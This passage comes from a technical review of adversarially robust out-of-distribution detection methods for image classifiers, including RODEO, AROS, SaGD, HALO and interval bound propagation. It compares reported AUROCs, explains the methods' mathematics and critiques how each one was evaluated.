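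RODEO chooses words close to the closed-set labels and doesn't exclude the held-out classes, which gives it an advantage here that isn't visible in its scores. If "cat" is in the closed set and "dog" is held out, RODEO may train on generated dogs and then be tested on real ones. A user who can guess the likely outliers should train on them, but the results are weaker evidence of how well RODEO detects outliers nobody anticipated.

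### The near outliers again

The third setting allows the most direct comparison with ATD. These are the AUROCs under the PGD attack:

| Outliers | CIFAR-10 closed set, ATD | CIFAR-10 closed set, RODEO | CIFAR-100 closed set, ATD | CIFAR-100 closed set, RODEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.893 | 0.831 | 0.846 | 0.960 |
| Flowers | 0.928 | 0.887 | 0.784 | 0.772 |
| LSUN | 0.681 | 0.851 | 0.477 | 0.831 |
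| iSUN | 0.659 | 0.787 | 0.456 | 0.756 |
| Birds | 0.681 | 0.760 | 0.645 | 0.742 |
| Places365 | 0.598 | 0.702 | 0.400 | 0.666 |
| COIL-100 | 0.572 | 0.595 | 0.436 | 0.431 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.461 | 0.463 | 0.243 | 0.373 |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 0.371 | 0.378 | 0.121 | 0.290 |
| Mean of all nine | 0.649 | 0.695 | 0.490 | 0.647 |

RODEO is meant to provide near outliers, yet with CIFAR-10 as the closed set it made almost no difference on the two nearest sets, TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100. On clean CIFAR-100 images it scored worse than ATD (0.756 versus 0.820), even though Mirzaei and colleagues had used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in the swap experiment to argue for near outliers. Most of the improvement was on images of scenes, which hardly resemble CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles.

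With CIFAR-100 as the closed set, detection of near outliers did improve, but the score of 0.290 is still far below chance. Robust detection of near outliers remained unsolved in both directions.

This is easy to miss in the paper's main results table. The caption gives 0.695 as the result for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, but it is the average over all nine outlier datasets. The paper also averages ATD's scores over only eight datasets, leaving out the other CIFAR dataset, on which ATD scored worst. The means in the table above use all nine for both methods, which slightly favours RODEO compared with the published averages.

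Another oddity is that each of ATD's nine attacked scores on CIFAR-10 is exactly 0.009 lower than in the 2022 paper. On CIFAR-100, the average is 0.017 lower, and so are the individual scores for MNIST, flowers, birds and CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 averages of OpenGAN, ordinary adversarial training, OSAD and ALOE are also 0.009 below their 2022 values. A new attack is unlikely to lower scores on digits, flowers and scenes by the same amount, and the 2024 paper doesn't explain the pattern, so it is doubtful that these scores are independent measurements. This probably has little effect on the comparison, since ATD's scores had already settled after 50 PGD steps.

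HAT, the strongest of the earlier defences in the 2022 tests, is missing from the comparison.

### Seven sources of outliers

To find out whether the generated images were responsible for RODEO's results, Mirzaei and colleagues kept its training procedure and replaced its outliers with others:

- Gaussian noise;
- photographs from ImageNet;
- MixUp, which blends ImageNet photographs with closed-set images;
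- FITYMI, which trains a diffusion model on the closed set and stops early, so that its images resemble the closed set but have visible flaws;
- GOE, which takes images from a pre-trained GAN and aims for regions where closed-set data are rare;
- Dream-OOD, which looks for unlikely points in a space shared by images and text and turns them into pictures with Stable Diffusion, a generator trained on 5 billion examples.

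This comparison uses the one-class setting. The last column is the average over CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), MVTec-AD, Head-CT (brain scans) and Covid19 (chest images).

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | MNIST, attacked | Head-CT, attacked | Mean of six datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.644 | 0.152 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.071 |
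| ImageNet | 0.873 | 0.693 | 0.428 | 0.013 | 0.365 |
| MixUp | 0.594 | 0.308 | 0.017 | 0.206 | 0.253 |
| FITYMI | 0.295 | 0.155 | 0.511 | 0.069 | 0.206 |
| GOE | 0.674 | 0.380 | 0.583 | 0.014 | 0.294 |
| Dream-OOD | 0.582 | 0.247 | 0.514 | 0.012 | 0.227 |
| RODEO | 0.874 | 0.702 | 0.946 | 0.686 | 0.656 |

RODEO does far better on average, but not on ordinary photographs. Training on ImageNet pictures as outliers worked almost as well for CIFAR-10, and it worked better for CIFAR-100 under attack, with an AUROC of 0.645 compared with RODEO's 0.613. ImageNet already contains many kinds of animals, vehicles and household objects, so a generator can add little. On brain scans, where ImageNet has nothing similar, RODEO raised the AUROC under attack from 0.013 to 0.686.

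In practice, it makes sense to look first for a large, varied collection of real images of the same general kind, and to generate outliers if none exists. Medical and industrial images are the obvious candidates for generation, though the weak result on MVTec-AD shows that it doesn't always help even there.

Detection also suffers when the training outliers are too close to the closed set. In the same comparison, a detector trained on FITYMI's images scored 0.295 on clean CIFAR-10 images, well below chance, and 0.230 on CIFAR-100. These images look so much like the closed set that the detector probably learned to reject real closed-set images. This is the problem in practice that the first row of the Gaussian example illustrates in theory, as does the perfect GAN generator, whose fakes only lower the scores of legitimate images.

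Mirzaei and colleagues had included this condition in their hypothesis. Training outliers, they argue, should be near, varied and also conceptually different from the closed set. To measure the first two properties, they combined three standard statistics into one number:

$$\mathrm{FDC} = \log\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{Density}\times\mathrm{Coverage}}{\mathrm{FID}}\times 10^4\right).$$

FID is the distance between two sets of images according to a pre-trained network. Density measures how closely the outliers cluster around closed-set images, and coverage is the share of closed-set images that have at least one outlier nearby. A high FDC is supposed to mean that the outliers are close to the closed-set images and varied.

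RODEO had the highest FDC on all six datasets, but FDC doesn't separate useful near outliers from mislabelled ones. On CIFAR-10, MixUp had a higher FDC than ImageNet (3.342 compared with 3.205), but its AUROC under attack was less than half as high. A MixUp blend of a cat and a chair still contains a cat, so training the detector to reject it gives a confusing signal. FDC may still help explain the failure on MVTec-AD, where RODEO's outliers had a coverage of 0.09, compared with 0.64 on CIFAR-10.

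Mirzaei and colleagues also name VOS among the methods they compare with, but give no scores for it in the results. VOS generates feature vectors instead of images, so RODEO, whose training perturbs pixels, couldn't use them without changes. AROS, a later method, trains on synthetic features.

RODEO attributes Dream-OOD's poor results to its generator, which tends to produce images in the style of its web training data, whatever the closed set looks like. Outliers generated by Stable Diffusion from text prompts alone failed in a similar way, with an attacked AUROC of 0.350 on CIFAR-10 and 0.022 on Head-CT. Starting from a closed-set image is a plausible remedy, since it preserves the look of a brain scan even if the generator is poor at depicting brains. But RODEO also uses a different generator and different prompts, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the starting image.

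### Class names, CLIP and mislabelled outliers

RODEO requires the name of the closed set. Traditional one-class detectors use only images, and multi-class methods such as ATD use labels only as numbers, so RODEO has information that most competing methods lack. Mirzaei and colleagues reply that anyone who deploys a detector knows at least the name of what it should accept, such as "healthy CT scan images". That is reasonable for real use, but the extra information makes comparisons with earlier methods less fair.

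Using CLIP doesn't by itself explain RODEO's robustness. EXOE, a detector built on CLIP, averaged 0.865 on clean images in the one-class tests and 0.003 under attack. RODEO uses CLIP only to make training data, and at test time an attacker has to fool the adversarially trained classifier.

Relying on words may still leave gaps, because Word2Vec judges similarity by how people use words, which can be quite different from visual similarity. A network trained on street scenes mistook a stroller for a motorcycle, but the two words tend to appear in different kinds of text. A method that searches for neighbours of "motorcycle" might find "scooter" and "car" long before "stroller", and so miss the object that the network misclassifies.

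The image filter meant to remove mislabelled outliers may also discard many of the damaged objects that the prompts request, because a picture of a broken screw should still match the word "screw". A looser filter would let through more images that still belong to the closed set. Such images are also more likely when the starting noise is low. The paper's appendix gives a noise range that begins at zero instead of 30%, and with almost no noise a picture of a cat would come out nearly unchanged. Mirzaei and colleagues don't report results for RODEO without the filters, so it isn't clear how well the filters work.

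Using descriptions of damage also means choosing what counts as an outlier. A detector in a factory should flag a scratched screw, but one used with an animal classifier shouldn't flag a cat because of a mark on its fur.

### What outlier exposure can cost

The same problem affects outlier exposure in general. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes semantic shift, which introduces new classes, from covariate shift, which changes how images look without changing their correct labels. Blurring a photograph of a cat, for example, is a covariate shift. A detector should flag a new class, but a good classifier should still recognise the blurred cat.

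Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure. They measured classification accuracy on images of the same ten classes from other sources, and on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and noise. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy under these shifts by more than 10%, averaged over three training runs. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. It improved detection of most new classes, but not of MNIST digits.

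Their explanation is that outlier exposure trains the network to be uncertain about a large range of inputs, and some of that uncertainty spreads to unusual pictures of familiar things. The experiment included no attacks or adversarial training, so it doesn't measure this effect in RODEO or ATD. The effect might be even stronger in RODEO, because it trains on altered closed-set images labelled as outliers. The RODEO paper reports only detection scores, which don't measure whether the classifier still recognises a cat in fog.

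Li and colleagues also tested an extra outlier class, the design that RODEO and ATOM use. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines from CIFAR-100, with cups and skyscrapers as the training outliers, and tested it on the other classes. It detected bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but often missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Two outlier classes are very few, so this is a harsh test of the design. It supports RODEO's aim, since words close to "porcupine" would probably include other small animals. Li and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that an extra class works only if its examples represent the outliers that will turn up, and that in applications such as driving, these are different each time. RODEO can widen the range of outliers a detector trains on, but a person or model still has to predict what that range should include.

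## Training methods of 2025: synthetic features and attacked synthetic outliers

AROS, a method that Mirzaei and Mathis presented at a 2025 conference, needs no outlier images, whereas RODEO needs an image generator and a guess about which outliers might appear. AROS makes artificial feature vectors at the edge of the closed set, then trains the detector so that small changes to the features should decay before they affect the score.

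The reported improvement is large, and it comes on near outliers, on which every earlier defence had failed. With CIFAR-10 as the closed set and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the AUROC under a two-sided attack rises from RODEO's 0.378 to 0.801. With the datasets swapped, it rises from RODEO's 0.290 to 0.670. Mirzaei is the first author of both papers.

### How AROS works

With CIFAR-10 as the closed set, training takes four steps:

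1. Train a ten-class classifier on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training, using ten PGD steps. Remove its last layer and keep the rest as a robust feature extractor with fixed weights.
2. Compute the features of all training images. Fit a Gaussian distribution to each class, with its own mean and covariance.
3. Draw random vectors from these Gaussians and keep only the least likely ones, until there are as many as there are training images. These are the fake outliers.
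4. Train a neural differential equation and a final layer with two outputs to separate the real features from the fake ones.

A test image passes through the extractor, the differential equation and the final layer. The detection score is the probability of the "out" class, so a high score indicates an outlier. Training uses attacks only in the first step. ATD, in contrast, attacks both its closed-set images and its real outliers through the whole detector.

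The main text and the appendix describe the third step differently. In the main text, a vector is unlikely if its probability density is below a threshold $\beta$ of 0.001. That number means little in hundreds of dimensions, because rescaling the features can change the density by many orders of magnitude. The appendix treats $\beta$ as a proportion, which makes more sense. AROS sorts the training images by likelihood and keeps a random vector only if it is less likely than 99.9% of them. If the Gaussians fitted perfectly, about one draw in a thousand would pass. Generating 50,000 fakes would then take about 50 million draws, which may be why the step takes seven hours.

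The fake outliers are probably very close to the closed set. The default extractor, a WideResNet-70-16, produces 1,024 features. In a Gaussian with that many dimensions, nearly all points lie at a Mahalanobis distance of roughly 32 from the centre, and the most extreme 0.1% start at about 34. A fake outlier is then only about 7% further out than a typical member of the class.

The density formula in the second step requires the inverse of each class's covariance matrix. On CIFAR-100 that inverse doesn't exist, because each class has 500 training images, fewer than the number of features. Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis score largely avoids this problem by sharing one covariance matrix among all classes. Mirzaei and Mathis don't explain how they dealt with the missing inverse.

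### A marble in a bowl

An ordinary residual network changes its features in a series of steps, adding a correction at each layer. A neural differential equation makes the change continuous. The features $z$ start at the extractor's output and move according to

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = h(z),$$

where $h$ is a small trained network. A numerical solver follows this motion from time 0 to time 5, and the final layer receives the result.

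A point $z^*$ where $h(z^*) = 0$ is an equilibrium, because features that start there stay there. It is stable in Lyapunov's sense if features that start close enough to it remain close, and asymptotically stable if they also return to it, as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl after a slight push. AROS tries to make the features of every clean training image and every fake outlier asymptotically stable equilibria. If an attacker then nudges the features, they should return to their original values.

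In one dimension, $dz/dt = -2(z - z^*)$ describes motion down a steep bowl. The distance from the equilibrium $z^*$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2t}$, so by time 5 it has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000.

With many features, the test uses the Jacobian matrix $J$ of $h$ at the equilibrium. Its entry $J_{ij}$ measures how a small increase in feature $j$ changes the speed of feature $i$. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if all eigenvalues of $J$ have negative real parts. Checking the eigenvalues directly during training would be expensive, so AROS relies on a simpler condition that guarantees them:

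$$J_{ii} < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad |J_{ii}| > \sum_{j\ne i} |J_{ij}| \quad \text{for every } i.$$

This is called strict diagonal dominance. Each feature's restoring effect on itself is stronger than the combined effect of all the other features on it. For example, the matrix with rows $(-3, 1)$ and $(2, -4)$ satisfies the condition and has eigenvalues −2 and −5.

The loss turns these requirements into penalties. For a training vector $z$, real or fake, it is

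$$L_{\mathrm{class}} + \|h(z)\|_2 + 0.05\exp\left(\sum_i J_{ii}\right) + 0.05\exp\left(\sum_i\Big(-|J_{ii}| + \sum_{j\ne i}|J_{ij}|\Big)\right).$$

The first term is the usual loss for telling "in" from "out". The second makes $z$ nearly an equilibrium. The third pushes the diagonal entries below zero, and the fourth makes them large in magnitude compared with the rest of their rows. The published formula has a minus sign before the sum in the third term, which would favor positive diagonal entries and so work against stability. The sign is probably a misprint, since the entries should be negative according to the accompanying explanation, and a plot of the trained network's eigenvalues shows that the loss pushes their real parts below zero.

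The final layer is orthogonal, so the weight vectors for "in" and "out" are perpendicular and each have length 1. The difference between the two logits therefore changes by at most $\sqrt{2}\,r$ when an attacker moves the layer's input by a distance $r$. An ordinary layer could have large weights that amplify the same movement far more. Training can't raise confidence by increasing the orthogonal layer's weights, so it has to move the two groups of features further apart.

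### What the stability theory leaves open

A very low loss doesn't guarantee a stable equilibrium, because the theorem requires diagonal dominance in every row, while the loss adds the rows together. If $J$ has −9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the two exponents are −8 and −10, so both penalties almost vanish. The equilibrium is still unstable, because any displacement along the second axis grows.

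The theorems also don't establish how large a bowl is. They guarantee that features return if the displacement is smaller than some positive distance, but that distance could be tiny. An attacker who changes pixels by 8/255 may move the features much further. If the attack moves a flower's features into a bowl for cats, a stable system will pull them towards the cats.

The guarantee also concerns the limit as time goes to infinity, but the solver stops at time 5. Mirzaei and Mathis prove that a suitable $h$ exists by constructing one of the form $h(z) = -\nu(z - z^*)$ around each class, with $\nu$ small enough to keep $h$ close to zero. With $\nu = 0.01$, this function would satisfy the theorem but shrink a displacement by only 5% before the solver stops, which is practically no protection.

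Finally, the proof assumes that the features of every clean image are at an equilibrium. Training can make this approximately true for the training images and the synthetic outliers, but it may not hold for a test image of a real flower, which was in neither group. The theory is a reasonable motivation for the loss, but the evidence that AROS works has to come from the experiments.

### The reported results

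The main attack perturbed both in-distribution images and outliers, using 1,000 PGD steps and ten random starting points. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for CIFAR images and 4/255 for larger images. The table lists the AROS results beside two sets of RODEO scores, one from the AROS paper and one from the RODEO paper.

| Closed set | Outliers | AROS, clean | AROS, attacked | RODEO, attacked (AROS paper) | RODEO, attacked (RODEO paper) |
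|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.882 | 0.801 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.930 | 0.864 | 0.382 | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 0.908 | 0.835 | 0.702 | 0.702 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.906 | 0.824 | 0.851 | 0.851 |
| CIFAR-10 | iSUN | 0.889 | 0.812 | 0.787 | 0.787 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.743 | 0.670 | 0.290 | 0.290 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.815 | 0.706 | 0.314 | not reported |
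| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | 0.770 | 0.692 | 0.666 | 0.666 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.743 | 0.681 | 0.631 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-100 | iSUN | 0.728 | 0.679 | 0.656 | 0.756 |

AROS improves on RODEO mainly when the outliers come from the other CIFAR dataset or are images of house numbers. On scenes, the two methods score much closer together. With CIFAR-100 as the closed set, the AROS paper reports lower scores for RODEO on LSUN and iSUN than RODEO's own paper did, under what appears to be the same attack. By the original figures, RODEO beats AROS on both datasets.

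The AROS paper appears to contain another error in ATD's scores. It lists 0.681 for LSUN and 0.659 for iSUN with both closed sets, but the RODEO paper had reported 0.477 and 0.456 with CIFAR-100. Someone probably copied the CIFAR-10 figures into the CIFAR-100 rows. This error raises ATD's scores, so it doesn't suggest bias towards AROS, but the smaller differences in the comparison deserve little trust.

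Under attack, near outliers are far harder than scenes for ATD and RODEO to detect. AROS's attacked scores on CIFAR-10 are more even, all between 0.801 and 0.864, with near outliers only slightly lower. Its clean score on LSUN is lower than RODEO's (0.906 compared with 0.990).

At a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, AROS wrongly accepts 39% of clean CIFAR-100 images and 45% of attacked ones. RODEO wrongly accepts 43% of the clean images and 81% of the attacked ones. An attacker therefore still has a good chance of getting an outlier past a detector with an AUROC of 0.8.

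When Mirzaei and Mathis split one dataset into known and held-out classes, AROS again led, though by less on MNIST, the easiest set. Under attack, it scored 0.863 on MNIST, against 0.850 for RODEO, and 0.582 on CIFAR-100, against 0.361 for ATD, the next best method. On brain scans from an Alzheimer's study, with healthy people as the known class and patients as the outliers, AROS scored 0.809 on clean images and 0.617 under attack.

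They also ran AROS on ImageNet, with all 1,000 classes as the closed set. Few robust detectors had been tested this way. Under attack, its AUROC was between 0.681 and 0.753 on five outlier datasets, and no other detector in the comparison exceeded 0.218 on any of them. Training took about 430 hours on one workstation graphics card, compared with 30 hours for CIFAR-10. Without an attack, AROS detected outliers less well than the best undefended methods. On photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, it scored 0.846 without an attack, while CATEX, a detector built on CLIP, scored 0.979 without an attack and 0.020 under attack.

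### Which parts matter

Mirzaei and Mathis replaced one component at a time and repeated the tests. Each cell gives the clean AUROC followed by the attacked one.

| Version | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | ImageNet against textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AROS | 0.882 / 0.801 | 0.743 / 0.670 | 0.783 / 0.692 |
| Without the stability terms in the loss | 0.814 / 0.176 | 0.684 / 0.127 | 0.764 / 0.188 |
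| Ordinary extractor, no adversarial training | 0.901 / 0.567 | 0.752 / 0.418 | 0.819 / 0.360 |
| Ordinary final layer | 0.856 / 0.673 | 0.669 / 0.571 | 0.754 / 0.607 |
| Random Gaussian features as fakes | 0.853 / 0.765 | 0.705 / 0.613 | 0.761 / 0.674 |
| Food-101 features added to the fakes | 0.904 / 0.816 | 0.757 / 0.681 | 0.792 / 0.704 |

The stability terms account for most of the robustness. Without them, AROS does worse than an adversarially trained classifier with OpenMax, which scored 0.278 on the first pair.

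The placement of the fake outliers matters much less. Replacing them with Gaussian noise unrelated to the closed set lowers the attacked AUROC by only 0.036 on the first pair, which is hard to square with the paper's argument that the fakes should lie near the closed set. In RODEO's experiments, however, robustness collapsed when noise images replaced generated photographs in training. Noise in a feature space may be a better training signal than noise in pixels.

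Synthetic outliers can still be too close to the in-distribution data. Mirzaei and Mathis found that $\beta$ made hardly any difference between 0.001 and 0.1. When they raised it to 0.5, so that even vectors of nearly typical likelihood counted as outliers, the AUROC under attack on the first pair fell to 0.530.

Adding the features of unperturbed Food-101 photographs as real outliers raised AROS's AUROC under attack by 0.011 to 0.015 on all six pairs tested. The gain was consistent but small, below the standard deviation of 0.016 across ten runs of full AROS on the first pair. If AROS is as robust as reported, real outliers are almost unnecessary.

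AROS also worked with a smaller extractor, a ResNet-18, reaching an AUROC of 0.822 on clean images and 0.744 under attack, so its lead over earlier methods doesn't come mainly from the size of the WideResNet. Starting from a vision transformer adversarially pre-trained on ImageNet raised the clean AUROC to 0.943 but lowered the AUROC under attack to 0.716.

### Can PGD see through the differential equation?

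The flattening that should protect AROS could also deprive the attack of a useful gradient. Inside a steep bowl, features end up in almost the same place wherever they started, so the final score barely depends on the pixels and its gradient is close to zero. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can still work with a small gradient if the sign is right. But the solver has limited precision, and a gradient thousands of times weaker than usual can be lost in numerical error. Even an accurate gradient doesn't show where the edge of the bowl is. Meinke and colleagues had run into a similar difficulty with ATOM and ACET, whose outputs are flat around outliers.

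Mirzaei and Mathis ran several checks that count against this worry:

- AutoAttack, without the parts that need more than two classes, lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 only from 0.801 to 0.789. Their version includes the gradient-free Square Attack.
- Adaptive AutoAttack lowered it to 0.764.
- Transferred attacks with a budget of 16/255 left it between 0.823 and 0.847, while direct PGD at that budget lowered it to 0.703. If the gradients were useless, the transferred attacks should have done more damage.
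- The AUROC fell steadily as the budget grew, from 0.855 at 2/255 to 0.831 at 4/255 and 0.801 at 8/255.

The ablation still gives a strong reason to doubt the attack. With an ordinary extractor, AROS still scored 0.567 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, although perturbations of 8/255 can usually move the features of an undefended network almost anywhere. Once a flower and a cat have matching features, nothing after the extractor can tell them apart, however stable it is. The same limit applies to ATD, which did collapse with an ordinary extractor, even though its average covered mostly far outliers.

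A score of 0.567 on near outliers therefore suggests that PGD missed some adversarial perturbations. The same could be true of full AROS, which differs only in its extractor. That extractor's adversarial training limits how far the features can move, so the true AUROC would be higher than with the ordinary extractor, but it could still be well below 0.801. Mirzaei and Mathis reported AutoAttack results only for the complete method, so these don't explain the ablation result.

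A more direct test would bypass the differential equation by perturbing an outlier until its features match those of a chosen CIFAR-10 image. This requires only the extractor's gradients, which are those of an ordinary network, and any outlier that matches must fool the whole detector. The attacker could also target the difference between the two logits, which keeps a usable gradient when the probability is stuck near 0 or 1. A further check would raise the perturbation budget until the AUROC falls to zero, as it must for any detector once the attacker can replace the whole picture. The paper reports none of these tests, so its 0.801 is best read as an upper bound that a better attack may lower considerably.

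The results for the paper's other stabilised networks also leave open whether stability is a remarkably effective defence or systematically weakens PGD. SODEF, a classifier whose stability terms AROS borrows, scored 0.653 on the first pair with OpenMax, without training on any outliers, while a differential-equation network without stability training scored 0.142. Comparing these networks with one another under the same attack can't distinguish between the two explanations.

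### Attacking generated images

AROS, like ATD, leaves its artificial outliers unperturbed. Azizmalayeri and colleagues had advised this because a generator is already trained to fool the discriminator. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* (2025), Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier instead perturbed their artificial outliers and found that this helped. Their method, abbreviated AOE, is unrelated to the AOE in the 2022 comparison, which trained on unperturbed outliers.

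They started with about 10,000 images from BigGAN, a large GAN trained only on the closed set. They doubled the variance of its random inputs, which makes it produce stranger images. These images served as the outliers while a pre-trained WideResNet trained for another ten epochs.

The detection score is the energy of an image,

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{l_c(x)},$$

where $l_c$ is the logit for class $c$. High energy indicates an outlier. Before each update, Botschen and colleagues moved every pixel value of the generated images by one step in the direction that lowers the energy:

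$$\hat{x} = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x E(x)).$$

The network was then trained to assign equal probability to every class for the perturbed image, as in outlier exposure. The closed-set images were left unperturbed because perturbing them made the results much worse.

The step size was 0.5, on a scale the paper doesn't specify. That is half the full range of brightness if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or about 31/255 if the images were scaled by their standard deviation, as is common for CIFAR. Both are far more than 8/255. A large budget is safer here than on photographs of real objects because the perturbed images still didn't resemble the closed set.

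These are the average AUROCs over eight outlier datasets, without any attack at test time:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 0.869 | 0.818 |
| Generated outliers, unperturbed | 0.938 | 0.844 |
| Generated outliers with random noise | 0.966 | 0.911 |
| Generated outliers, attacked | 0.968 | 0.937 |

Attacking the outliers improved detection on both datasets and lowered classification accuracy by less than one percentage point. Random noise alone produced nearly all of the improvement on CIFAR-10 and about 70% of it on CIFAR-100, so the attack itself adds a clear benefit only on CIFAR-100. Two of the eight test sets consist of pure noise, so training on noisy images may have had an unfair advantage.

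The evidence on robustness is weaker. Botschen and colleagues perturbed only the outliers at test time, with a single gradient step. Their detector stayed well above chance at every budget up to 1.0, while the one trained on unperturbed outliers dropped below chance on some datasets once the budget passed 0.75. The test was mild, as shown by how large a budget it took to push this undefended detector below chance. Chen and colleagues' PGD attack at 8/255 had got nearly every outlier past a similar detector.

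The attack also targeted a different quantity from the detection score. It tried to make the class probabilities less uniform, but the detector uses the energy. Adding the same number to every logit lowers the energy by that number without changing the probabilities, so the attack did not use one of the easiest ways to fool the detector.

This result contradicts ATD's advice less directly than it seems to. BigGAN was trained beforehand, whereas ATD's generator keeps changing during training. ATD's advice rests on a tiny difference under a two-sided PGD attack, while Botschen and colleagues mainly improved detection of clean outliers. ATD also perturbs real outliers in training, which might make attacking the generated ones redundant. The experiment shows that attacking a fixed set of generated images needn't harm a detector, which fits RODEO's good results with the same practice.

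They also found that a single gradient step worked better in training than PGD. That is plausible for clean detection, since a rough perturbation may help almost as much as a precise one. But it doesn't justify preferring single steps when training a detector that has to withstand PGD.

### SaGD: robust to which attack?

Li and colleagues' SaGD also uses no outlier dataset. It combines adversarial training with a search for a flat minimum of the loss. The detection score is the distance between a test image's features and those of its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training images, so a high score indicates an outlier.

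The adversarial training used Jitter instead of PGD. Jitter is an attack designed to move the classifier's output away from the correct label. It rescales the logits, because an attack can fail when their range is too narrow, and adds random noise to the output so that the search doesn't always follow the same path.

Averaged over clean images and five attacks, with CIFAR-10 as the closed set, the ablation gives:

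| Adversarial training with Jitter | Search for a flat minimum | AUROC | Outliers accepted at 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.795 | 69.1% |
| No | Yes | 0.804 | 73.4% |
| Yes | No | 0.945 | 32.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 0.948 | 27.7% |

Adversarial training provides nearly all the benefit. The sharpness-aware part that gives the method its name adds little to the AUROC, although it reduces the share of accepted outliers. Replacing Jitter with PGD in training lowered the average AUROC to 0.717 and the clean AUROC to 0.603, so the method is very sensitive to the choice of training attack.

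The five test attacks are standard attacks on classifiers, and Li and colleagues don't describe adapting them to the detection score. Their results suggest that the attacks were mostly ineffective against it. An attack aimed at the score shouldn't improve detection, but with CIFAR-100 as the closed set, four of the five did. SaGD's AUROC, for example, was 0.873 on clean images and 0.881 under PGD.

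The SaGD experiments also gave ATD an AUROC of 0.839 under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.688 in ATD's own tests. The outlier datasets differ, but the gap is more likely due to a weaker attack in the SaGD experiments. SaGD may well be robust to attacks on its score, but these experiments don't test that. The 2020 experiments that made OSAD look strong didn't test OSAD against attacks on its score either.

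### HALO: one objective for clean and attacked images

HALO returns to training on real outliers and perturbs both those and the closed-set images. ALOE had done the same, but its loss uses only the perturbed images. HALO's loss has separate terms for clean and perturbed inputs, following TRADES, the classifier training method that HAT is also based on.

The derivation starts from a detector with score $g(x)$, high for outliers, and threshold $\tau$. Let $g'(x) = g(x) - \tau$, which is positive when the detector flags an input, and let $y$ be $+1$ for an outlier and $-1$ for an in-distribution image. Training should then minimise

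$$\phi\left(g'(x)\,y\right) + \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \phi\left(g'(x)\,g'(x+\delta)/\lambda\right),$$

where $\phi$ is a loss that falls as its argument rises. The first term is small when the detector judges the clean input correctly. The second is small when the perturbed input falls on the same side of the threshold as the clean one, whether or not that side is correct. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy and consistency, so a user can choose how much clean performance to give up.

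HALO adds a version of HAT's helper term to keep the decision boundary from moving further than the perturbation budget requires. ATD also uses HAT, but only to prepare a fixed feature extractor, whereas HALO trains classification and detection together in one network.

HALO's threat model includes attacks on the detection scores of both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. Its main comparison is with ALOE, OSAD, TRADES and ATD. Averaged over the datasets of the OpenOOD benchmark, HALO's AUROC exceeded that of the next best method by 0.032 on clean images, 0.090 when only in-distribution inputs were attacked, 0.068 when only out-of-distribution inputs were attacked, and 0.054 when both were.

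These gains are modest next to the 0.42 claimed for AROS on a single pair of datasets, but they come from a conventional network, without a differential equation that could obscure its gradients. They also suggest that it is worth designing the detector's loss to balance clean and attacked performance. Azizmalayeri and colleagues had sought that balance from HAT's extractor.

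## Certified bounds and smoothed scores, 2020 to 2026

AROS's 0.801, like every other robustness figure so far, comes from an attack that may have missed worse perturbations. A certificate is a proven limit that the detection score for a given image cannot pass under any perturbation within the budget.

Suppose a detector gives an outlier, a picture of a flower, a score of 0.2, where higher scores mean in-distribution. The strongest known attack raises the score to 0.4, and a certificate proves that it can't exceed 0.5, so the true worst case lies between 0.4 and 0.5. Over a whole test set, the true worst-case AUROC likewise lies between the certified AUROC, which scores each outlier at its certified limit, and the attacked AUROC, which scores each outlier at the highest value an attack found. A detector without a certificate gets a certified AUROC of 0, even if it is quite robust.

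### Intervals instead of numbers

Interval bound propagation is a simple way to compute such a limit. It replaces each pixel value with the interval of values an attacker could give it, then works out layer by layer the interval that must contain each neuron's output. Let $\underline{z}$ and $\overline{z}$ be the lower and upper limits of a layer's inputs, $W_+$ and $W_-$ the positive and negative parts of its weights, $b$ its bias and $\sigma$ the ReLU function. The limits of its outputs are

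$$\overline{z}_{\mathrm{next}} = \sigma\left(W_+\overline{z} + W_-\underline{z} + b\right), \qquad \underline{z}_{\mathrm{next}} = \sigma\left(W_+\underline{z} + W_-\overline{z} + b\right).$$

Take one neuron with two inputs, 0.5 and 0.4, weights of 2 and −3, a bias of 0.5, and a perturbation budget of 0.1. Its output is highest when the first input is as large as possible and the second as small as possible:

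| | First input | Second input | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Upper limit | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lower limit | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 |

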